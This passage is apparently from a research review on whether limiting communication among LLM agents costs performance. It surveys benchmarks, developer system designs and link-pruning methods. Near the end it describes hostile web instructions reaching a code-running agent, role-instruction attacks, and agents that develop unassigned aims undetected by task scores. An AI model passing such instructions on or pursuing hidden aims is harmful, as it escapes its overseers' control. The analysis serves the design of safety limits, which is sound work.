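People have the same problem, though to a lesser degree. On three hand-written tasks, human groups scored 12.5 per cent before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it, while individuals with all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 groups scored 0.8 per cent before discussion and 23.3 per cent after it, while GPT-4.1 with all the facts scored 73.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 made better decisions than people when it had all the facts, but it was worse at finding out what the others knew.

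To find out why the agents failed, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2. The agents could draw the right conclusion once they had the facts, so they had failed because they didn't share enough of them. Changing the prompt helped less. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7 per cent when the agents were told that they had different information, and 46.7 when they were told to share everything.

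A short protocol worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't reveal that the agents hold different facts.

| Model | Open discussion, 65 tasks | Open discussion, 18 tasks | Protocol, 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
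| GPT-4.1 | – | 3.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.0 | 17.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 39.4 | 4.3 | 74.3 |

(Accuracy in per cent, with four agents on the 18 tasks.)

These gains look too large. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were a random sample, yet both Gemini models did far worse on the 18 than on the full benchmark. GPT-4.1 also scored 32.1 per cent on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. Either the sample was unusually hard or the baseline runs differed. Relative to the full-benchmark scores, the protocol would add about 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 35 for Flash-Lite. Those would still be large gains from changing what agents say without changing whom they can reach.

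GPT-4.1's score did not rise steadily with more rounds of discussion. It scored 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 23.3 after 15 and 13.3 after 20, though with only three tasks the differences could be due to chance. Larger groups seemed to benefit less from discussion. The gain was 35 points with three agents and less than one with seven, but each of the larger group sizes was tested on only five tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

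### When agents have to calculate together

In HiddenBench, everything the group needs to know fits in a few sentences. The tasks in Silo-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, are closer to data processing. Each agent receives an equal share of a dataset, and every agent must give the correct answer for the whole dataset.

The 30 tasks fall into three levels. At Level I, agents can summarise their own data and combine the summaries, for example to find the largest number. At Level II, an agent mainly needs data from its neighbours in a sequence, as with a running total. At Level III, it may need data from any other agent, as with sorting. Liu and colleagues ran every task with three models, six group sizes and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files), for a total of 1,620 runs. Agents decided for themselves what to send and to whom.

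DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the three models. Its success rate, averaged over group sizes, was 62 per cent at Level I, 35 at Level II and 12 at Level III.

| Level | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (combining summaries) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| II (neighbours' data) | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| III (data from anywhere) | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

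(Percentage of agents with the correct answer, for DeepSeek-V3.1.)

Scores decline partly because larger groups face more data. Every agent's share stays the same size, so 50 agents face 25 times as much data as two. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the whole dataset to a single agent running GPT-OSS-120B. At Level III, it scored 80.0 per cent on the two-agent datasets, 60.0 on the ten-agent ones and 26.7 on the 50-agent ones. The groups scored 41.0, 9.0 and 0. The gap between the groups and the single agent therefore rose from 39 points to 51, then fell to 27 because the single agent also failed most of the time on the 50-agent datasets.

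These figures are rough. Pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents average 62 per cent over the three levels in this comparison, but 34 per cent in the main results. If the lower figure is right, dividing the data reduces performance by more than this comparison suggests.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the faults in about 300 runs, half of which had succeeded, into three types.

- Agents submitted an answer too early in 37 per cent of runs. One agent in a group of 100 answered after contacting 28 others, and gave 208 instead of 114.
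- Agents ended with different answers in 30 per cent. In one run, 86 out of 100 agents agreed on a value, but the group as a whole submitted 12 different ones.
- Agents had all the data and miscalculated in 29 per cent. One group added up to 619 instead of 620.

A run could have more than one fault. If no successful run had a fault, about three-quarters of the failed runs included an early answer.

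Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but reason about it badly. The miscalculations fit this description, but the most common fault does not. An agent that answers after contacting 28 of 100 colleagues has not gathered the information, even though nothing prevented it from doing so.

The agents chose sensible patterns of communication. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent, forming a star. For running totals they mostly wrote to their neighbours, and for sorting they wrote to almost everyone. The star was a handicap at Level III, where the central agent had more data than it could handle.

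### How much could a limit take away?

Let S be the score of a single agent with all the information, F the score of a group that divides the information and communicates freely, and L the score of the same group under a communication limit. Then

S − L = (S − F) + (F − L).

Agents can lose performance because the information is divided among them and they use messages badly, or because their communication is limited. HiddenBench and Silo-Bench measure only the first loss, so their large gaps are not estimates of the capability tax, which is the second. MAFBench comes closer to measuring the second by comparing sparse topologies with a fully connected one.

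The second bracket matters mainly when the information has to stay divided. Otherwise a developer can give all of it to a single agent, which scores 50 points higher than an unrestricted group on the average HiddenBench task.

The two benchmarks suggest a ceiling for the tax, though they don't measure it. Limiting communication should not lower a group's score by more than communication was raising it, since the agents can still use what they each know. By this reasoning, cutting every link would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on HiddenBench by about 45 points and leave GPT-5 Nano's unchanged. Restricting messages would also not hurt a group of 50 DeepSeek agents that can't sort anything even with unrestricted messages.

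For the same reason, opening more channels may do little for agents like these. On Silo-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 20 per cent of the time with direct messages and 14 per cent with broadcasts, which send each message to everyone. Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest of the three models, also did better with direct messages, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better with broadcasts. Agents in the larger groups used few of the channels they had. In groups of 100, DeepSeek agents sent an average of about 14 messages each over a whole task, although each could contact 99 others. Limiting each agent to 14 contacts of its choice might have changed very little, but fixing those contacts in advance could have excluded the agents it needed to reach.

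Restricting communication could reduce performance more as agents improve. On HiddenBench's four-agent tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 7 per cent of the time before discussion and 32 per cent afterwards, so talking added 25 points. If the protocol really brings them to 80 per cent, talking adds more than 70 points, and a restriction could take away far more. A limit that has little effect when developers adopt it may therefore reduce performance substantially a few model generations later. The newest models named in these four sets of tests, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the capability tax on current agents could already be larger than in these tests.

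On the other hand, better agents should also lose less information in a sparse network. Suppose each agent has probability q of passing on a fact it has heard. The fact then survives a path of d links with probability about q^d. At q = 0.8, it survives two links 64 per cent of the time but seven links only 21 per cent. At q = 0.99, it survives seven links 93 per cent of the time. So L rises along with F, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

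The loss probably depends on how much information the agents have to exchange. An evacuation group needs to share only four short facts, which reliable agents could do on almost any connected topology, given enough rounds. A group sorting a large dataset would still face communication bottlenecks that better agents can't remove. The communication limit would then cause the better agents' failures on such tasks, whereas failures by less reliable agents can't be attributed to it.

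## Does the tax appear in coding, research and other long tasks?

Coding, web research and office work take many steps, and an agent often has to see the result of one step before it can choose the next. Several agents can divide these tasks, but they may duplicate each other's work or make conflicting choices. Controlled experiments have compared ways of organising agents, and some developers have described the systems they run. Neither the experiments nor the descriptions compare agents whose communication is limited with agents that can contact any other agent, so one can only infer the size of the tax.

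### One agent against four types of group

The broadest controlled comparison is a study of how agent systems scale, which covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and type of system. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same tools and prompts. They compared a single agent with four types of group, each with three workers in the standard set-up.

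- In an independent group, the workers never communicate. An aggregator joins their outputs together without checking them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised group, an orchestrator assigns work and reads the results, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised group, every agent reads every other agent's messages, and they debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between workers.

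| Benchmark | Typical task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse a company | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| Workbench | Manage email and calendars | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many web pages | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 | – |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
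| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported software problem | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | Configure a system by typed commands | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

(Percentage of tasks solved, averaged over models. Whole numbers are approximate.)

Groups did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft, and the researchers' transcripts suggest why. On a finance question, one worker could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and then the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised group split this into three jobs, one of which was to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

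Centralised groups are connected as a star and decentralised groups are fully connected, so comparing their scores gives some evidence about the effect of communication limits. The fully connected groups scored higher on four of the six benchmarks, and 2.2 points higher on average. This difference does not measure the capability tax, because a developer under a limit could also use a single agent or an independent group. If the limit banned all links between workers, the best permitted system would still match the best system of any type on four benchmarks, but would trail it by 3.5 points on Workbench and 2.8 on BrowseComp-Plus.

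The BrowseComp-Plus gap did not persist in tests of three newer models. The centralised groups scored 48 per cent with GPT-5.2, 44 with Gemini 3 Pro and 48 with Gemini 3 Flash. The decentralised groups scored 48, 50 and 40, slightly lower on average. Independent groups scored only 35 to 40. Cutting all communication therefore seems to lower scores much more than cutting only the links between workers, though part of the drop is probably due to the aggregator not checking anything.

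In the hybrid groups, workers under an orchestrator also had some direct links to each other. Compared with the centralised groups, they scored 6.4 points higher on PlanCraft and 1.6 higher on Terminal-Bench, but 2.7 lower on Finance Agent. The other differences were half a point or less. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, rose from 1.8 to 12.4 per cent. A simpler arrangement for direct messages might have avoided some of these failures, so the result is stronger evidence against this hybrid than against peer links in general.

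These comparisons are imprecise because each model attempted only 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Terminal-Bench, so the confidence interval for a single score typically extends about 20 points either way. The groups were also very small. An orchestrator with three workers has half of all possible links, and three agents in a ring are fully connected. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much a group of 100 would lose if each agent had only a few links.

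### How much extra work do groups do?

In debate, a ring saves tokens because each agent reads fewer answers. In the scaling study, however, the centralised groups took slightly more turns than the fully connected groups.

| System | Average turns | Overhead | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
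| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

The overheads are percentage increases in the number of turns. For a centralised group, (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 is 285 per cent. The researchers also describe these percentages as extra tokens, but turns vary in length, so the number of tokens need not rise with the number of turns.

They say they gave every system the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. Yet they also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised groups, although the study's averages put both success rates at about 46 per cent. If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would have been almost equal too. Perhaps the budget left out the tokens that agents spent on communication. If so, the single agent did as well overall with fewer tokens, and the comparison is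 less fair to the single agent than it appears.

### What does 17.2 measure?

The study's error amplification figures are its most widely repeated results. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work*, an online explainer, reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that an orchestrator reduces this to 4.4 times. If these were failure rates, they would mean that communication prevents about three-quarters of a group's failures.

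The latest version of the study describes 17.2 and 4.4 as estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work arises when coordination goes wrong. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed on about 53 per cent of tasks, so even a group that failed every time would fail less than twice as often. Independent groups failed on 63 per cent, 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and centralised groups failed about as often as the single agent. The same version of the study gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this kind of ratio.

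The researchers also fitted a regression to see which features of a system predict its success. Error amplification had no significant effect (p = 0.658), and neither did its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's score was significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for the 19 effects tested.

This doesn't prove that the spread of errors is harmless. The researchers assigned one amplification figure to each type of system and used it on all six benchmarks, so the regression had only five distinct values. It could not easily separate the effect of spreading errors from other differences between the types, such as those between independent and hybrid groups. The same problem affects their finding that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. The formula they fitted implies a success rate of 33 per cent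 for hybrid groups, which actually scored 45 per cent.

Their best-supported result is that adding agents tends to bring little benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 solved 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent with the best group, whereas Gemini 3 Pro went from 36 to 50 per cent. The threshold is only a rough guide, since groups on average gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the single agents scored 34 per cent. But if the pattern holds, a communication limit will matter less for any given task as models improve, because a developer can hand the task to one agent. The tax would then apply mainly to new, harder tasks that one agent cannot yet do.

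### When messages take time

In most of these experiments, an agent loses only tokens by waiting for a reply. But in *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) tested groups in a game where time spent reasoning or exchanging messages left less time to play. The agents explored, gathered resources and made tools. Wood was easy to collect, but more valuable resources, such as iron and diamonds, required better tools and more agents acting together.

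Teams of three or six agents worked without messages, under a leader, or in a chain where each agent sent a message in turn before any of them acted.

| Team | No messages | Leader | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-5.4 agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 3 GPT-5.4-mini agents | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 6 GPT-5.4-mini agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 3 Llama 4 Scout agents | 30 | 24 | 18 |
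| 6 Llama 4 Scout agents | 33 | 51 | 20 |

(Average score over five runs.)

The strongest model did best by a wide margin when its agents exchanged no messages. A leader helped only the teams of six weaker agents. With five runs each, the gain for GPT-5.4-mini could easily be chance, but the gain for Llama 4 Scout is large compared with the variation between runs.

Lost time explains much of this. Six GPT-5.4 agents completed 68 steps of the game without messages, 46 under a leader and 21 in a chain, where everyone had to wait for the last speaker. But they also scored half as much per step under a leader as without messages. This may be partly because later steps are worth more, once a team has the tools to mine valuable resources. Yang and colleagues also noticed that agents in a chain tended to follow earlier speakers and were slow to try for anything new.

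Messages did improve some of the planning. Six GPT-5.4 agents attempted fewer tasks whose prerequisites they lacked when they had a leader, and none when they were arranged in a chain. But a team that attempts only easy tasks will also make few of these mistakes.

The experiment has no fully connected group, so it can't show how much a sparse group loses. It does show that a speaking order can do more harm than a lack of links. A safety rule that made every message pass along a line would probably hurt performance in a task like this, but banning messages altogether would not have made the GPT-5.4 teams do worse than they did under the other two arrangements.

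Yang and colleagues also built COOP²-Repair, which predicts when a joint plan will fail and opens a temporary channel between the agents involved. Those agents can bring in others if they need help. In one run with GPT-5.4-mini, three agents kept gathering wood until COOP²-Repair intervened, then made tools and collected stone and coal. A fixed communication limit would block some of these channels unless it allowed for them in advance. The tax could therefore be larger for agents that know when to ask for help than for agents that exchange messages on a schedule.

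### What developers built

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system that follows the orchestrator-and-workers pattern. A lead agent plans the research and creates workers, which Anthropic calls subagents, to investigate different parts of the question. Each worker searches separately and reports to the lead agent, which can create more workers. Once the lead agent judges the research sufficient, another agent adds the citations.

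Early versions of Anthropic's system created as many as 50 workers for simple questions, and agents distracted one another with too many updates. The lead agent also gave workers instructions that were too vague. When it asked for research on a semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's problems in 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded mainly by improving the instructions. The lead agent now gives each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, and it follows rules about how many workers to use for each question.

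A Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. This shows that a star can be very useful, but the star probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic estimates that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The star's advantage would presumably shrink if the single agent could use as many tokens.

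Anthropic does not report a version in which workers can message each other, so the test can't reveal a capability tax. It does mention a drawback of the current design, which is that the lead agent waits for a whole set of workers to finish. In the meantime, the lead can't redirect the workers, they can't coordinate with each other, and one slow worker can hold up the whole system.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had taken a very different position one day before Anthropic's account appeared. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), its co-founder Walden Yan argued that most developers shouldn't build multi-agent systems. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), jxnl.co's report on a session with Yan, compares dividing a coding task to a game of telephone, because important information gets lost as agents pass it on. Yan's example is a clone of the game Flappy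 Bird. As My Weird Prompts retells it, one agent makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird that doesn't match it, and the orchestrator has to reconcile the two.

According to *Cognition / Devin*, a set of notes on Yan's post, his first principle is to share agents' full traces (the whole record of what they have done) instead of individual messages. A worker that receives only a summary has no record of which decisions other agents have already made. Cognition's solution was to keep the work, and therefore the context, with a single agent.

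Yan revisited the question ten months later in *Multi-Agents* (2026). When Cognition announced the post, it said that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used several agents for "a few specific flows". According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a guide for company founders, the new rule is that additional agents may research or review as long as only one agent writes. This is a fairly small retreat, because the writing agent still makes all the decisions that could clash, and the others mainly give it information and criticism.

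Other coding products also have few direct links between workers. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour's *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), which introduced MAFBench, puts Cursor, Claude Code, Cline and OpenHands in the same category. In each, an agent can delegate work to others, and agents communicate only by delegating work and returning results. The links therefore form a tree, and two workers under the same agent don't message each other directly. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people use through messaging apps, has the same structure.

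Orogat and colleagues left these products out of their experiments because the vendors fix how the agents work together, so nobody can vary the links while holding everything else constant. Their finding that fully connected groups are better at reaching agreement comes from other software. Still, the products provide some evidence about the tax. Their developers could have let workers message each other but did not, either because they saw little to gain or because they expected current models to use such links badly. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time". If that is the main reason, developers could add these links as models improve.

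### Shared files

The graph of messages can be much sparser than the flow of information between agents. Anthropic recommends that workers save some of their output to a shared file system and give the lead agent only a reference to it. This avoids copying long documents through the conversation and preserves details that a summary would lose. The lead agent can open the whole document, and so can any other agent with access to the folder.

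An orchestrator with ten workers has ten links out of a possible 55, a density of 0.18. If all 11 agents can read and write in the same folder, each can read what any other has written there, and the density is effectively 1. Coding agents are likely to be connected this way even if nobody planned it, because their job is to edit files. A worker that opens a module another worker has just rewritten learns about that worker's decisions without exchanging a message. Comments in the code, test results and lists of unfinished tasks can carry information in the same way.

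A message arrives in an agent's prompt, but an agent has to look for a changed file and may not notice it until something breaks. Shared files therefore let every pair of workers communicate without ensuring that they do.

The controlled experiments have a milder form of this problem, because agents with "no communication" send no messages but may still learn something from what the others do. All the agents in PlanCraft can see the inventory, and Yang and colleagues' teams without messages still shared a world where one agent's actions changed what was left for the others.

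This makes the success of delegation and return hard to interpret as evidence about communication limits. If a limit applies only to messages, these products suggest that it would impose little or no tax, but agents could still use the files to develop a shared aim. If the limit also covers files, it offers more protection, but the success of a system with a shared repository is no longer evidence that the tax is small. A coding group would need separate copies of the repository and an agent or person to merge the changes. The group would then tend not to discover the clashes that Yan worries about until the merge.

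A better test would give the same orchestrator and workers the same job under three conditions: no access to each other's files, read-only access, and the same access plus direct messages. The difference in results between the first two would show how much file access helps, and the difference between the last two would show whether messages add anything. None of the developers' accounts includes such a comparison.

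### Full context or isolated workers?

Yan's case for sharing full context is strongest when several agents make parts that have to fit together. Programmers make many small choices that nobody would think to mention in a summary, such as what to name a function or how to handle an empty input. Another agent's work may depend on any of these choices. As in the lookup problem, the sender can't tell which ones will matter, so sending everything avoids having to guess.

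Sharing full traces can take more context than an agent has. Suppose ten workers each produce a trace of 30,000 tokens. A worker that read all the others' traces would take in 270,000 tokens on top of its own work. The lead agent in Anthropic's system can hold only 200,000 tokens before the program starts to cut its context. If each worker sends a 1,000-token summary instead, the lead agent reads 10,000 tokens. In research, this compression is a large part of the reason to use workers. Anthropic also argues that separate workers explore more independently because none is committed to a path another has chosen.

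Whether isolation does harm therefore depends mostly on what the workers produce. Agents that search different sources may duplicate work, but one agent's reading doesn't make another's wrong. When agents write parts of the same program, however, each can do a good job and the result may still not run. Cognition's later rule and Anthropic's system are compatible on this point, since Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for groups of agents, and both arrangements have one agent combine the results.

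The scaling study gives some support to Yan's argument. On SWE-bench Verified, a single agent beat all four types of group, though most of the gaps were only one to three points. But his argument also implies that agents should lose track of less when they can all read each other's messages, and decentralised groups overlooked earlier information more often (11.2 per cent) than centralised groups did (8.3 per cent). The rate in independent groups was 24.1 per cent. An orchestrator that reads every worker's results seems to keep track of the context at least as well as a group whose members all read each other's messages.

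Cognition's position is also weaker evidence for a capability tax than it may seem, because Yan's original advice was to use one agent, which a communication limit would still allow. The tax would arise on projects too big for one agent, which several agents have to write together. Neither the scaling study nor COOP² tested such a project. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is one repair to an existing program, and a question in Finance Agent takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes.

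On such a project, the missing links between workers may not be the main source of lost performance. In the Flappy Bird example, the agent drawing the bird needed to know the style of the background. It could have learned this from the other worker, or from an orchestrator that had set the style beforehand or could answer a question partway through. Anthropic's lead agent could set such details beforehand but couldn't answer questions partway through, because it waited for its workers to finish. Letting workers ask the orchestrator questions while they work would add no links to the star network, and it could remove some of the loss that developers now attribute to isolation.

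## Can better network design remove the tax and keep the limit?

A developer who can use only a few links between agents can try to pick the best ones. Several research teams have written programs that pick links automatically, and they report large token savings with little or no loss of accuracy. These programs may not reduce the capability tax, however, because a developer without a communication limit can use them too. The tax shrinks only if the links that a safety rule permits are nearly as good as the best links overall.

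### Cutting the weakest links

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) introduced AgentPrune in *Cut the Crap* after noticing that groups often do well with fewer links. When they removed 10 to 30 per cent of the links among four GPT-3.5 agents at random, accuracy on MMLU rose by up to 2.8 per cent. AgentPrune is meant to identify which links to remove. It treats links that carry messages within a round, which exist because agents speak in turn, the same way as links that carry messages from one round to the next.

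1. The developer picks a starting topology, and the program gives each link a weight, which acts as the probability of using that link.
2. The program uses these probabilities to draw ten versions of the graph, and the agents answer a few training questions (between five and 20) with each version.
3. The program scores the answers and adjusts the weights. Links that appear in successful graphs gain weight.
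4. After this short training period, the program deletes the 30 or 50 per cent of links with the lowest weights. The remaining links stay fixed for all later questions.

The adjustment in the third step follows a standard formula from reinforcement learning,

∇E[φ] ≈ (1/M) Σ φ(Gₖ) ∇ log p(Gₖ),

where M is the number of graphs drawn, φ(Gₖ) is the score of graph k and p(Gₖ) is the probability of drawing it. The program also penalises complicated patterns of weights, partly because simpler patterns have proved more resistant to attacks on other kinds of network.

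On MMLU, AgentPrune cost $5.60, compared with $43.70 for the best existing topologies, with similar accuracy. But the saving depends heavily on the original system. AgentPrune reduced the MMLU cost of AutoGen, a popular toolkit for building groups of agents, only from $7.54 to $6.09. It reduced the cost of GPTSwarm, which uses many tokens to search for a good topology, from $47.60 to $23.05. Zhang and colleagues report that AgentPrune removed 28 to 73 per cent of the input tokens in these two systems, though by their own token counts the saving for AutoGen on GSM8K was only 12 per cent.

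AgentPrune also averaged 89.7 per cent over six benchmarks with five GPT-4 agents, compared with 86.6 for a fully connected group and 87.0 for standard debate. AgentPrune started with links both within and between rounds, whereas each of the other groups had only one kind, so some of its roughly three-point gain may come from the extra kind of link rather than from cutting links.

The pruned groups were not very sparse either. A fully connected group that loses half its links still has a density of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 of a ring of six.

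### A new graph for each task

AgentPrune can use one fixed graph for a set of questions. G-Designer instead uses a neural network to adapt a dense starting graph to the task. *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with GPT-4o in which G-Designer averaged 90.0 per cent over six benchmarks and AgentPrune averaged 88.1 per cent.

In *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) build the graph gradually. They first run ordinary topologies on 50 training questions and train a small network to predict a graph's accuracy and token use. A diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, then turns random noise into a graph in 50 steps. At each step the program draws five candidate graphs and continues from the one with the best predicted balance of accuracy and token use. Accuracy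 on GSM8K was 94.1 per cent with the predictor and 88.4 per cent without it. G-Designer scored 92.1 per cent and used 15 per cent more tokens.

The method had little to search because the teams were so small, with four agents for most benchmarks and three for MMLU. Three agents have six possible one-way links, which makes only 64 possible graphs, and a developer could try most of them.

GoAgent chooses whole teams instead of single agents. A language model first proposes about 16 small teams, such as one in which a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator work in sequence. The links inside each team are fixed. For each question, a trained network picks teams one at a time and decides which earlier teams should send their results to the new one. Chen and colleagues trained this network on graphs that had produced correct answers with few teams and links. GoAgent averaged 93.84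 per cent over the six benchmarks. It used about 17 per cent fewer tokens than the best earlier method on MMLU and GSM8K, the only benchmarks in the token comparison.

Chen and colleagues' scores for the older methods match those Shen and colleagues had published, so the fully connected group here is probably the same unusually weak one. Standard debate, which scored 87.5 per cent, is a better baseline. But GoAgent also chooses which experts work on each question, so its lead over debate does not come from the links alone.

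### Random peers and early stopping

These methods are all based on the assumption that it matters which agents read which others. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, the University of Liverpool's September 2026 study of debates among eight agents, tested this assumption. The setups it tested included the ring, peers redrawn at random every round, and links learned in the style of AgentPrune. The table gives averages over five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini.

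| How the program chose peers | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 14 | 76.3 | 57,300 |
| Learned links | 14 | 76.3 | 57,600 |
| By how much the agents disagreed | 14 | 76.5 | 57,300 |
| One fixed neighbour, one random peer | 14 | 77.1 | 57,500 |
| Random peers | 14 | 76.9 | 57,400 |
| Random peers | 3 | 77.3 | 12,400 |
| Random peers, stopping once answers settled | varied | 77.2 | 18,600 |

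Random peers did as well as learned links. The token saving came from stopping early, since random peers used as many tokens as the ring when both ran for 14 rounds. The researchers did not stop the ring at round three, so the ring might have done just as well with the same saving.

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods. With GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, two sets of runs with random peers and three rounds scored 43.3 and 48.7 per cent, a much larger gap than any between the averages in the table. The learned version also adapted AgentPrune so that every agent had to read exactly two peers, so it could not save tokens by cutting more links.

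The study shows that sparse debates perform about equally well, but it has no fully connected group, so they can't be compared with unrestricted communication.

Its results are still encouraging for communication limits. It tested seven ways of choosing peers over 14 rounds, and their average scores were within 1.4 points of each other. If accuracy hardly depends on who reads whom, a developer can choose the links for safety and lose little accuracy. This applies only to debates, though. When only one agent has a crucial fact, the others need a path to that agent.

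### Choosing who speaks next

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) address that harder case. Their program, released in August 2026, runs a discussion among agents that each hold a private fact, as in HiddenBench. After every message, each agent rates how likely each answer is. The program then estimates how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added anything new and whether the group is agreeing too soon.

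Based on these estimates, it asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact or contribute concise evidence. The first two requests go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. Some versions can also end the discussion and call a vote.

With simple fixed rules for choosing requests, groups averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench over 12 models. Groups that took turns without this guidance averaged about 26 per cent, and agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them averaged 70. The rules may explain only part of the gain. Babu and colleagues took the 26 per cent from earlier HiddenBench results, and in their own discussions they told every speaker to share relevant evidence and to say clearly if it ruled out an option. Results from HiddenBench's short protocol had already shown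 how much such instructions help. In a separate test with one model, choosing the speaker by these rules was only slightly better than taking turns.

The program's most computationally demanding step seems to add little. Before accepting a request, the program tries every possible request from the same point in the discussion and compares the results. This check's statistical guarantee covers the program's own measure of a good discussion, not whether the final answer is right. For the same 12 models, the fixed rules averaged 82 per cent without the check and 83 per cent with it.

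In Consilience, only one agent speaks at a time, but every agent reads the same transcript. The density is therefore 1, and communication is not limited in the sense that matters for safety. Consilience shows that a group can use a few well-chosen messages to combine scattered facts, which would help if each message had to pass a safety check.

### Useful links and risky links

Pruning ranks links by how much they help with the task, not by risk as a communication limit does. Suppose a coding group has one agent that reads web pages, one that writes and runs code, and two that test it. The testers have little to tell each other, so pruning would probably remove the link between them. The link from the web reader to the coder may be the most useful in the group, because the coder needs documentation, but it could also carry hostile instructions from a web page to an agent that can run them.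 Pruning would keep this link, while a communication limit might forbid it or require its messages to be checked.

Pruning protects a group when the dangerous agent is also bad at the task. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the instructions that give agents their roles, a fully connected group's accuracy on MMLU fell from 83.1 to 78.4 per cent, while the accuracy of a group using AgentPrune fell only from 84.7 to 83.9. When Jiang and colleagues made one agent produce wrong output on GSM8K, a group using their design lost 0.3 points and a fully connected group lost more than two.

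But these tests provide little evidence about agents that develop an aim nobody gave them. Such agents might still answer every question correctly, and the scores used for pruning would then show no problem. Pruning could even make things worse by favouring links through which agents influence each other strongly. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, extra links spread mistakes and correct answers about equally well, and a link that spreads correct answers well may spread an unwanted aim just as well.

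A developer can avoid some of this conflict by applying the limit first and optimising afterwards. AgentPrune gives weights only to links in the starting topology, so it can't restore a link that the developer has left out. Jiang and colleagues' program could discard any candidate graph with a forbidden link before it picks the best one. It would then return the best topology it can find within the limit, which a fair measurement of the tax requires. The remaining tax would come from useful links that the limit forbids, which optimising within the limit can't recover.

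### Low density without isolation

Choosing peers at random keeps each exchange sparse, but not the debate as a whole. In the Liverpool debates, each agent read two of its seven peers at a time, so the density in any exchange was 2/7, or 0.29, the same as in a ring of eight. A full debate has 13 exchanges, so the chance that an agent never reads a particular peer is (5/7)¹³, or about 1 per cent. Nearly every agent therefore reads nearly every other agent directly, as in a fully connected group.

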